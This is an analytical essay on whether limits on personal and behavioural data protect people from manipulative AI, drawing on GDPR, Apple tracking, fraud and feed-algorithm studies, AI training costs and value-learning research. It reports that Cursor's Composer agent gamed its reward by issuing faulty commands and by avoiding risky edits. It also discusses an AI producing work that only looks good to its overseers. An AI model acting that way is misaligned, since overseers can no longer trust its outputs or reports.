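Supporters of the general privacy bills mostly argued about privacy, consumer rights and the cost of complying with many different laws. Manipulation featured more in the arguments for chatbot bills. Winters and colleagues write that the limits they propose on personal data would make chatbots much less able to use "dangerous and manipulative companion-like features", though they also call using chats for advertising a privacy violation. EPIC lists manipulation and deception among the harms of chatbots, but in its testimony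 for A5607 it emphasized companies' liability and the exploitation of personal data. S. 4199, a Senate bill on chatbots, includes a finding that ads in a chatbot's answers may "subtly steer users toward certain products".

These reasons help explain why the laws exempt product research and ads based on activity in a company's own app. Such uses reveal nothing new to outsiders, so a privacy law can sensibly exempt them, but they are among the most important to restrict if the aim is to prevent manipulation.

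## Whether past limits on data reduced collection and harm

A limit on data can fail as a safeguard if companies keep collecting as much as before, or if they collect less but people are no better protected. Researchers have looked for both failures in limits already in force. Most of their results concern advertising, fraud and social media, because the limits they studied took effect before many people talked to chatbots.

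### Data storage after the GDPR

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares about 16,000 European companies with about 16,000 American ones, all customers of the same large cloud-computing provider. In the second year after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison with American companies would predict. The 26% is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a reduction of about 23%.

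The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a European and an American retailer each store 100 terabytes before the law, and two years later the American one stores 200 and the European one 150. The European retailer stores 25% less than it would have if it had grown like the American one, and the method attributes that gap to the law. This is right only if the two would have grown alike without the law. Nobody can prove that, but European and American companies' storage had followed the same path for two years before the GDPR, and Demirer and colleagues compared companies only with others in the same industry that used the cloud about as much. Cloud prices in Europe and the US did not diverge either.

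As the example shows, a company can store 26% less data without deleting any. European companies may well have held more data about people in 2020 than in 2018.

The researchers could also see how much data a company stored but not what it contained. A company that deleted old security video and kept every customer's purchase records would look the same as one that did the opposite. Data that could be used for manipulation, such as a list of people with gambling debts, can also take up very little space. The drop in computing suggests that companies gave up some data they had been using, not just forgotten files. But storage fell most in manufacturing, by 40%, compared with 25% in software and 18% in services, so companies may have cut back mainly where they needed the data least.

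Demirer and colleagues used data from a single cloud provider, but this is less of a concern because the results were similar for companies that used no other provider and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers. It is more limiting that they left out companies with data on both sides of the Atlantic, because the GDPR covers those only partly. This excludes companies like Google and Meta, whose records matter most for manipulation by AI.

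### Tracking and advertising

Several studies that Demirer and colleagues review found that websites used fewer tracking tools after the GDPR. But one found that the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers, and another found that targeting became more effective. A law that requires consent can therefore reduce the number of profiles companies hold while making the remaining profiles more useful to them.

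*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) examined how people's use of websites changed under the law. The pattern fit better with websites losing some of their ability to attract visitors by using data, and with people thinking more about privacy, than with consent banners putting people off. If websites did lose some of that ability, the law restricted one kind of targeting.

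European privacy laws older than the GDPR had the largest measured effect of any data limit on persuasion. A study described in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) found that the laws reduced the effect of banner ads on people's stated intention to buy by 65% on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a perfect ban on data would have removed only about a twentieth of an AI's persuasiveness.

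The two results are compatible because a chatbot, unlike a banner ad, can make up for a missing profile by talking to the person. The 65% loss also includes the effect of ads for things people would have been glad to buy. The study measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought.

### Enforcement

Regulators have enforced the GDPR widely, but mostly through small fines. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines, a quarter of which were for less than €2,000. The total exceeded €3 billion, of which €1.2 billion came from a single fine against Meta in 2023. That fine was for sending Europeans' data to the United States, so it did little to limit what Meta could learn about them. In countries where businesses considered the regulator strict, the amount of data companies stored fell by about 6 percentage points more than elsewhere, but this difference could be due to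 chance.

The DSA has a shorter record. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* counted 15 investigations by the European Commission. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. In November 2026, the Commission issued another preliminary finding against TikTok, this time because its recommender system can lead users down "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok can still contest the finding.

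Weak enforcement makes the existing evidence harder to interpret, because when a law leaves people no safer, the reason may be that data contribute little to harm or that companies didn't comply. A limit that a company builds into its own platform avoids this problem because apps can't easily ignore it.

### Apple's tracking prompt and fraud

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask for permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies combine what different apps and websites record about the same person. By March 2022, only 17% of users had agreed. The rules on Android phones did not change.

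Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, used this difference to test whether less tracking led to less fraud. They compared US zip codes rather than individual iPhone and Android owners, because iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and fraud complaints don't record what phone someone has. They used location data from phones in shops and banks to work out each zip code's share of iPhones before the change. The complaints, which are about financial companies, came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that publishes them by zip code.

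Suppose two zip codes are in the same county. One has 40% iPhones and 100 complaints a year, and the other has 50% iPhones and 80 complaints. This difference doesn't show that iPhones affect complaints, since people in the second zip code may be richer or less inclined to complain. After Apple's change, complaints in the first zip code rise to 130. If the second had followed the same trend, it would now have 104. If it has 98 instead, the estimated effect of having more iPhones when Apple restricted tracking is 6 fewer complaints. Bian and colleagues found that for every 10 percentage points more iPhones, a zip code had 6.1% fewer complaints than the general trend would predict.

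For Apple's change to be the cause, nothing else can have reduced complaints in places with many iPhones at the same time. The evidence for this is fairly good:

- Before the change, complaints had followed similar trends in places with many and few iPhones. The gap appeared within two months of the change and grew.
- The US government's pandemic payments had attracted a lot of fraud, but no such gap appeared when they went out.
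- Complaints about credit reports and debt collection, which often involve misused personal data, fell by 5.5% and 5.7%. Complaints about mortgages and student loans did not clearly change.
- A change in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. In 2017, Congress repealed rules that would have made internet providers get consent before using or sharing sensitive data such as browsing histories. Complaints then rose more in places whose providers collected more data.

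The size of the effect is much less certain. Adjusting for income, education, age and unemployment reduced the estimate by up to half. An earlier version of the study put the drop at 3.21%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In a much broader database of fraud reports, which includes many kinds of fraud that don't depend on stolen data, the drop was only 1.1%.

The 6.1% also looks too high because, when extrapolated, it implies that a place where everyone refused tracking would have less than half as many complaints as a place where nobody did, even though criminals have many other ways to get personal data. The 1.1% implies about 13% fewer complaints, which is more plausible. Based on the smaller figure, Bian and colleagues estimate that Apple's change prevented about $274 million in losses a year, or just under 5% of the losses Americans reported in 2021. Some of that fraud may have moved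 to Android users instead, although the researchers found no sign of this.

Restricting data probably did reduce a real harm, but that harm was mostly identity theft rather than manipulation. A thief who takes out a loan in someone's name uses that person's data to deceive the bank, and doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything. Making such data scarcer would protect people from an AI that commits identity theft, but it wouldn't necessarily make them harder to persuade.

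Some of the fraud that Bian and colleagues describe is closer to manipulation. Epsilon, a large data broker, sold lists of financially vulnerable people to swindlers who ran sweepstakes, astrology and psychic scams. Epsilon later agreed to pay $150 million. The swindlers used the lists to choose whom to approach, which is what Herley's analysis suggests data are good for. Bian and colleagues don't estimate how much of the drop in fraud came from scams of this kind.

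### Experiments that turned off the algorithm

Social media provide a more direct test of influence, because a platform can show people the newest posts first instead of choosing posts for them. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues did this for some Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, polarization and political knowledge did not significantly change over three months.

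This doesn't show that the usual algorithm has no influence. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argued that a chronological feed is a poor baseline, partly because it shows people more untrustworthy content. It also noted that stable attitudes generally don't respond to short-term product changes.

A newer experiment suggests the influence may come early and then persist. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to use either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect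 on political views. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off.

If influence usually works this way, a data limit introduced today would mainly protect new users, such as teenagers opening their first account or adults trying a personal agent for the first time. It would not undo what earlier systems did to people's opinions.

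However, the shift in opinions may not have depended on personal data. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, which a platform can do for all users without knowing anything about them. A chronological feed removes both the profiling and the ranking, so neither experiment shows what a limit on profiling alone would achieve. Researchers could test this by comparing a personalized feed with one that shows everyone the most popular posts.

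Experiments that switch a sample of users to another feed also can't show what would happen if everyone switched. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated switching everyone to a chronological feed. In the simulations, the debate consistently became less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' hostility toward the other party. People shared slightly fewer posts on average, but they shared more in about a third of the simulations.

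### How many people choose a feed without profiling

It's unclear how many people use the profiling-free feeds that the DSA requires. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to find out how often users switch to them. Before Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 24% of the participants were using X's chronological feed. That suggests a sizable minority will choose an alternative if it is easy to find, although X did not introduce that feed in response to the DSA's rule.

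The option wasn't easy to find on Facebook and Instagram. After the Amsterdam court's ruling, Meta changed its Dutch apps in January 2026 to make the option more accessible and to remember users' choices. Fabbri notes that the case came from Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and not from a regulator. The ruling did not change the apps in other EU countries, and Meta has appealed it to the Dutch supreme court. Official audits had not caught the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors had called the option "directly and easily accessible", and criticizes the audits for overlooking how users experience such controls.

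Choosing the option may not reduce the data a platform holds, either. The EU's data protection authorities have proposed that platforms stop collecting data for profiling while the option is switched on, but Meta objected that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires this. If Meta is right, the company can keep updating a user's profile after the user leaves the profiled feed.

Experience with other optional protections is discouraging. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, examined internal documents from lawsuits against Meta and TikTok and found that fewer than 2% of minors used many of the companies' safety tools, such as screen-time limits and break reminders. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on its reminders. TikTok at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

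Apple's prompt worked much better because an app gets no identifier unless the user agrees. Under Apple's rule, 83% of users were not tracked, while a protection people have to find and turn on may cover almost nobody. The effectiveness of a limit on what an AI may remember or infer about its users would probably depend just as much on the default setting.

### What carries over to advanced AI

The fraud study may overstate how well limits on collection would protect people from an AI that already holds data about them. Bian and colleagues explain that fraudsters need fresh data. A stolen password works only until its owner changes it, and a person's location is useful only while they are there. Cutting off new data therefore hurts fraudsters quickly, even if they keep the data they already have. Some facts that a manipulator could use stay useful much longer. Records from 2019 showing that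 a man repeatedly fell for miracle cures may still help an AI target him in 2030. To protect him, a law would have to make companies delete old records as well as stop collecting new ones.

Limits on law-abiding companies can also affect people who ignore the law. After Apple's change, discussions about Apple devices on criminal web forums fell by more than 30% compared with discussions about drugs, weapons and human trafficking. Prices for financial data and data from mobile phones rose, which suggests that such data had become scarcer. Bian and colleagues consider this evidence indicative rather than conclusive, because much criminal trade happens where researchers can't see it. The same reasoning applies to the concern in the 2023 LessWrong post that an AI might buy data through shell companies or steal it. Such an AI would find less to buy or steal if fewer companies had copies.

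Limits on data collection don't help against anyone who can still collect the data directly. The GDPR does not cover national security, so an intelligence agency could use its own records to train or instruct a manipulative AI. A company beyond the reach of European or American regulators could do the same with data from its apps' users.

The most important exception is legal, since Apple's rule restricts tracking across different companies' apps and websites, but an app can still record everything people do inside it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) points out that the GDPR also favors companies that deal with consumers directly over advertising firms that don't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the economic studies and concludes that the costs of the GDPR fell on small firms and that the resulting market concentration benefited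 large ones.

Apple's limits on tracking across apps deprived conventional advertisers of some information, because a shopping app can't see what its customers read elsewhere. A company with a popular chatbot loses much less, because people tell the same chatbot about their work, health, money and relationships. An iPhone user who tells ChatGPT that she can't stop gambling sees no tracking prompt from Apple, because she has given the information to OpenAI herself.

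## What limits would cost in AI capability

A rule that kept OpenAI from storing or learning from the gambler's chats might protect her, but it could also make ChatGPT worse. AI companies use data about people to give models general abilities such as reasoning and programming, to improve existing products, and to serve each user well. A limit could hurt one of these uses very little and another a lot.

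### General ability

Large language models get most of their general ability from material other than behavioral data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists web pages, software code, mathematics, licensed datasets, physical texts and synthetic data (text and images generated by other AI models). The text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic also trained the model on data from users, but does not say how much.

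Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check. A model writes a program, the computer tests it, and training reinforces what the model did if the program passes. This requires no reactions from users. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, took an openly available model called Kimi 2.5, trained it further on code, and had it practice in a simulated version of the editor. The resulting model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. However, Cursor has not disclosed all of its training data, so its users' data may have contributed.

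Anthropic provides a rough natural experiment because in 2025 it went from training on some of its users' chats to training on many more. Before the change, it trained Claude Opus 4, released that May, on public web pages, private data from other companies, work by paid contractors, text Anthropic had generated itself, and data from users who had opted in. The model was strong enough that Anthropic released it under ASL-3, a stricter safety standard than it applied to the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. So a company could build one of the leading models of the time without training on most of its users' conversations.

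Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) asked people on free and individual paid plans, but not business customers, to let the company train its models on their new or resumed chats and coding sessions. Anthropic said the data would help it detect harmful content more accurately and improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. If users agreed, it would keep the data for five years instead of the usual 30 days.

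Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then, but they were improving before, and the company changed many other things at the same time, so outsiders can't separate the effects. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which grades the company's disclosures, gave it no credit for disclosing the size of its training data or which products its user data came from. Anthropic could measure the benefit of users' chats by training one version of a model with them and one without.

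User data could also become more important. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) that developers have already scraped nearly everything they can, and that people's conversations with chatbots will become more valuable. Synthetic data and tasks with answers a computer can check can replace some of the missing data, but a computer can't check whether someone got good advice about a divorce, so companies need users or paid raters to judge it.

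### Improving a product from usage

Some of the clearest published gains from usage data come from programming assistants. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns the model 0.75 points, a rejected one costs it 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

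0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores best if it shows a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. After this training, a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but ignored far fewer.

The gains were smaller for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on users' reactions increased the share of its edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. They still train Composer mainly in simulation, which they say works very well, but they find users much harder to simulate than computers.

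Composer also learned to game its reward, as chatbots trained on ratings have done. At first, Cursor discarded any examples in which the agent issued faulty commands, so the agent learned to issue them when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

GitHub improved a similar feature about as much without training on its customers' reactions. It first trained its model on records of finished code changes, but the model was too cautious because such records don't show how people edit unfinished code. GitHub then recorded staff volunteers as they worked. A small, carefully selected set of these recordings produced better models than a larger, less selective one. GitHub later had another AI grade the model's suggestions and used the grades to train it. The May 2025 release showed 18.8% fewer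 suggestions, and developers accepted them 23.2% more often.

These figures are close to Cursor's, although the two companies started from different models. GitHub still needed its customers to test new versions. It tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer before it found one good enough to replace the May release. A ban on training with customers' data would therefore have hurt GitHub much less than one that also covered such tests.

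GitHub changed course in March 2026, announcing that it would train on individual customers' interactions with its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. It said that data from Microsoft employees had already increased acceptance rates in several programming languages, and that customers' data would help with a more diverse range of uses. It did not say how large the increase was.

A limit on how long Cursor may keep data would have little effect on Tab's capability, because Cursor needs only about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. A ban on training with users' reactions would reduce capability more, but lawmakers could limit the loss by exempting programming tools. Programmers often find out whether code works, so their reactions are a better guide to quality than a lonely person's rating of an AI companion. But people also use general chatbots to write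 code, so the exemption would have to depend on the conversation as well as the product.

### Serving one person

USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) describes an experiment by Tianshu Sun and colleagues on 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba on one day in the summer of 2019. For about half of them, the algorithm that recommends products on the home page received no personal data, such as age or past clicks and purchases, so it had to rely on which products were popular. These customers were 75% less likely to click on a recommended product and spent 81% less through the recommendations.

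The 81% drop overstates the loss, because customers could still search for what they wanted. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, analyzed the same experiment and found that extra purchases through search made up for 52.8% of the lost sales. These purchases increased spending through search by only 6.4%, so customers must already have been spending much more through search than through recommendations. These figures imply that total spending through the two fell by about 5%.

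The loss was also uneven. The number of different products that Alibaba recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun teaches, and the top 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots. Sales from recommendations fell by 90% for small and medium-sized sellers and by 79% for leading ones. A limit on personalization could therefore help big brands at the expense of sellers with unusual products.

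The experiment lasted only a day, so the long-term effects of limiting data could be larger or smaller. Alibaba had no time to redesign its home page, for example by basing recommendations on what a customer clicks during the current visit. But customers who kept seeing irrelevant products might eventually have gone elsewhere.

Personal data mattered much more to these recommendations than it has in experiments on political persuasion. One reason is that people differ more in what they want to buy than in which arguments convince them. The best generic political argument works on many people, but most Alibaba customers have no use for its most popular product. If the same is true of AI assistants, limiting tailoring could make them considerably less helpful without making them much less persuasive.

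However, the lost sales didn't necessarily harm customers, who might have regretted some of the purchases. The experiment didn't measure regret. Recommendations made without personal data also influenced people. Yuan and colleagues found that the algorithm without data showed customers about 300% more groceries and furniture, and that customers then searched for about 20% more of these products. Even people who had previously shown little interest in them searched more.

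The personal agents now on sale need access to some data. An agent can't move a dental appointment without seeing the calendar or pay a bill without access to an account, so banning such access would make the product unworkable. But the agent can read a calendar without its maker keeping a copy, building a profile or training on what it saw. Even Maryland's strict rule would permit the access, since the customer requested the service. If the agent remembered nothing, a vegetarian would have to mention her diet every time she ordered food. She could avoid this by writing her own list of preferences, which would probably leave out information that could be used to manipulate her, such as the time of day when she is easiest to persuade.

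### Where more data stop helping

Additional data usually improve a model less and less, so a company may be able to give up a lot of data at little cost. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, developed a method for deciding when to stop collecting. The company collects a batch of data, trains its model on samples of different sizes, and measures the error each time. It then fits a curve to the results:

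error = a · x^(−b)

Here x is the number of records, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Improvement typically goes through three phases (little progress at first, then steady gains, then hardly any), so the method fits a separate curve to each. The company stops collecting when, judging by the slope of the curve, more data would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold.

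Suppose a service predicts how people will rate restaurants, with a = 40 and b = 0.5. After 10,000 ratings the error is 0.40, and another 1,000 would reduce it by about 0.02. After 40,000 ratings the error is 0.20, and another 1,000 would reduce it by about 0.0025. If the service stops when another 1,000 ratings would reduce the error by less than 0.001, it will stop at about 74,000 ratings.

In a test on people's ratings of businesses, the method stopped at 41% of the available data, close to the ideal 42%. The most common approach, which fits a single curve to all phases, would have stopped at 62% because it projected that the steady gains would continue.

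The result depends heavily on the threshold. In another test on the same ratings, making the threshold five times stricter about lost accuracy raised the ideal stopping point from 22% of the data to 75%. A company that sets its own threshold can therefore justify collecting most of the data it wants, just as it can by choosing its own purpose.

The method also works less well for individuals. More data sometimes made the predictions for a particular user worse, and techniques that request only the most informative ratings collected a large share of those ratings from a few people. A frontier AI company would have to train many models to draw the curve, and it would have no single measure of error for a chatbot used for tasks as different as translation and tax advice.

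Even where the method works, it may do little to prevent manipulation, because the records a company can most easily do without are often ones a manipulator doesn't need either. If 41% of the data is enough to predict what people like almost as well as the full data, it is probably also enough to predict what tempts them.

### Techniques that need less data

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimization in machine learning, compares techniques by whom they protect the data from. An intruder might intercept the data during collection, steal them from storage or extract them from the finished model, and a technique that prevents one of these may not prevent the others. The survey is about who can see information, which is a separate question from whether a technique would also reduce manipulation by the AI of the company that uses it.

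| Technique | How it works | Likely effect on manipulation by the company's own AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Trains a model across people's devices and collects only updates to the model | Little, since the model learns much the same patterns |
| Differential privacy during training | Adds noise so that no one person's record has much effect on the model | Little, since general patterns remain |
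| Computing on encrypted data | Trains or runs a model without decrypting the data | Little, since the model can be the same |
| Synthetic data | Trains on artificial records that imitate real ones | Little, if the artificial records preserve people's weaknesses |
| Data selection | Drops examples that add little to performance | Little, since the useful examples remain |
| Feature selection | Drops whole types of information, such as age or location | Some, if it drops what a manipulator needs |
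| Active learning | Requests only the examples or facts that would help the model most | Some, for facts the company never requests |
| Assistants that limit what they share | Pass on to other companies only what a task requires | Little, though other companies learn less |

Most of these techniques reduce how much personal data is exposed, not how much an AI can influence people. Some still require the company to collect all the raw data first. Staab and colleagues note that this is true of the usual form of differential privacy, and that a model trained with it needs more data to reach the same accuracy. With federated learning, a company that tries to can sometimes reconstruct people's raw data from the model updates it receives.

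Reducing exposure would still help against an AI that steals or buys data. But a technique makes the company's own AI less able to manipulate people only if it removes information the AI would otherwise use. A shopping assistant could work with a customer's clothing size and budget without ever receiving the times when she buys on impulse. The assistant would lose little capability if those times didn't help it find clothes that fit.

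### The industry's case for flexibility

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025) argues that strict limits on personal data can conflict with building effective AI. CIPL is a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and by member companies. It wants regulators to apply data minimization in a "contextual and flexible manner" and to accept large datasets where a legitimate purpose requires them.

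The first stage of training often needs large and varied datasets, and developers can't always predict which data will turn out to be useful. Accuracy and fairness can also require more data. A company may need to know applicants' race and sex to check that a hiring tool doesn't discriminate, and the EU's AI Act requires sufficiently representative data for some systems.

These are good arguments against a crude limit on the total amount of data, but they offer much weaker support for keeping behavioral records. The first stage of training relies mostly on text and images, and a company can test a hiring tool for bias without knowing when applicants are awake at night. CIPL itself writes that data must be essential to a purpose, not merely useful. If regulators applied that standard strictly, much of the data companies keep to increase engagement would fail it.

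CIPL proposes that companies define their purpose, consider alternatives that use less data, and check whether the benefit of additional data flattens out. This resembles Shanmugam and colleagues' method. But companies would apply the test themselves, and it measures how much the data help the product, not how much they help the product manipulate people. If regulators accepted bringing users back as a purpose, a company could pass by showing that every additional record makes its assistant better at doing so.

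### Competition

D. Reed Freeman Jr., a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that if a state lets companies use data only for the purpose consumers provided it for, "You can't train." This may be true of training on users' chats, but companies can still train on licensed text, synthetic data and tasks whose answers can be checked. Calli Schroeder of the privacy group EPIC questioned whether more data is always better, since a model trained on uncurated posts also learns from conspiracy theories and other errors. Another lawyer, Eduardo Ustaran, said the Chinese company DeepSeek's model matched its rivals with much less data. He said needing less data can be a competitive advantage because collecting and processing data takes time, money and energy.

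DeepSeek is better evidence about the total amount of data than about behavioral data, which may be a small part of it. The strongest competitive argument for using behavioral data is that it lets products improve through use. Cursor, for example, can learn from hundreds of millions of requests a day, which a new rival can't. If only some countries banned this kind of training, companies elsewhere could keep using it to improve their products and then sell them in the countries with the ban. People there would get models shaped by foreign users' reactions, while local developers fell behind.

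Within a single market, the same ban could help newcomers, because it would remove an advantage that grows with a company's number of users. A ban on sharing or selling data could hurt them, since a start-up has more need to buy data than a company with a billion users does. Lawmakers who want to limit manipulation without entrenching the largest companies therefore have a reason to restrict how every company uses its own users' data, not only whether companies can share or sell it.

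Companies can also exaggerate the competitive threat. Amba Kak of AI Now told Bloomberg Government that the industry is willing to play regulators off against one another by warning each that it risks falling behind. Companies could make such warnings easier to check by publishing how much worse their models perform without users' data.

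## What limits would cost in value learning and in detecting manipulation

Limits on behavioral data could also make AI less safe. An AI that knows less about people may be worse at working out what they want, and researchers who can't see how people use AI may miss manipulation.

Value learning conflicts with keeping AI ignorant of people. To help a man who keeps putting off a visit to the doctor, an AI has to know that he wants to stay healthy and that he is afraid of bad news. The same knowledge would help a swindler sell him a fake cure.

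### Whether AI should model people at all

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked whether researchers should try to build advanced AI that knows as little as possible about people. They wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small mistake could turn a system that predicts what people want into one that uses those predictions to manipulate them.

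One of Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments is that experts' approval of an AI's work is weaker evidence of its quality if the AI can predict what they will approve of. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts review the design. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also has an accurate model of what experts approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The better such a student does, the less a teacher can tell from the score how well they know the subject.

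They also worry that if a programming error reversed an AI's goal, an AI that has learned what makes people happy would probably do more harm than one that solves abstract puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties. It's hard to tell an AI what a good transit system is without telling it about the people who will ride it. Even puzzles contain some information about the people who made them. Human oversight is also a problem, because an AI learns about its supervisors from their corrections.

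Their proposal goes much further than a limit on behavioral data. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human-made text and video. Without clicks and chat logs, today's chatbots would mainly lose their knowledge of particular users and of what users respond to.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that a capable machine that pursues a fixed goal is dangerous because people can rarely specify a goal completely and correctly. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behavior as the "ultimate source" of information about them. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch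 it off, because if they want to, that is evidence that it has misunderstood their preferences.

Russell thinks some uses of behavioral data are unsafe. He warns that algorithms designed to maximize clicks will learn to make people more predictable, and he considers keeping AI from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy an unsolved problem.

His approach would still work under many limits on data. In what he calls an assistance game, the machine learns from a person while helping them, and that person can deliberately teach it. A household robot could learn how a family likes its kitchen without anyone's browsing history. A broad ban on inferring things about users would do much more damage, because such a machine works by making those inferences.

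### Working backward from behavior

The standard method for learning values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides which outcomes earn a reward, and the AI learns to earn as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the AI infers from someone's behavior what rewards that person seems to be pursuing.

This requires an assumption about how people turn their values into choices. A common one is that people tend to choose what they value most but make random mistakes. As a formula:

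P(a) = e^(β·R(a)) / Σ_b e^(β·R(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and R(a) is how much they value it. The sum runs over all the options b they could have chosen, including a. β measures how consistently they choose the option they value most. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose that option.

Suppose a woman chooses a gambling app over a book on 80 of 100 evenings. With β set to 1, the formula implies that she values gambling more than reading by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. In a sample this size, the observed 80% is typically off from her true rate by about 4 percentage points. Observing 10,000 choices would shrink that error to about 0.4 points. But if she gambles because she can't stop, the extra data would make the AI more confident in a wrong estimate of what she values.

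### The same actions fit any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is much more general. They divide a person into a set of values and a "planner", which is everything that turns those values into actions, including reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behavior and any set of values, some planner would produce that behavior from those values.

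Take a woman who gambles every evening. At least four explanations fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Gambling more than reading | She does what she values most |
| Reading more than gambling | She does what she values least |
| Neither | She gambles regardless of her values |
| Reading more than gambling | She means to read but can't resist the app's notifications |

Watching the gambler for another year wouldn't help, because every explanation predicts that she will keep gambling. Putting her in new situations wouldn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the observer still can't tell which explanation is right.

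Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, fails here because absurd explanations like the first three are very simple, while a realistic account of human biases is long and complicated. Any realistic account also has a counterpart that is about as simple, with the opposite values and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever values it is given.

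Value learning therefore needs assumptions that observation can't supply, for instance that people who say they regret something usually mean it. People routinely make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on when somebody is acting irrationally. So the result shows that collecting more behavioral data won't be enough, but it doesn't rule out an AI learning what people value.

A manipulator doesn't have this problem. A casino doesn't need to know which of the four explanations is true, because all of them predict that the woman will accept free bets. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, likewise predicts people's choices without establishing what they value. More records can therefore help a manipulator immediately, but they help a well-meaning AI only if it has the right assumptions about which actions reflect a person's values. This is a good argument for limits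 on data collection where behavior and values often differ, as with gambling, but a weak one for groceries, where what people buy is usually a fair guide to what they want.

### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines the same problem on social media. In its example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. An online platform that wants only to make its users happy can make the host's mistake if it judges their happiness by what they consume.

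In their model, a user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability q that she still has something to gain from the next one. She wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average, but the number she actually sees is:

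1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

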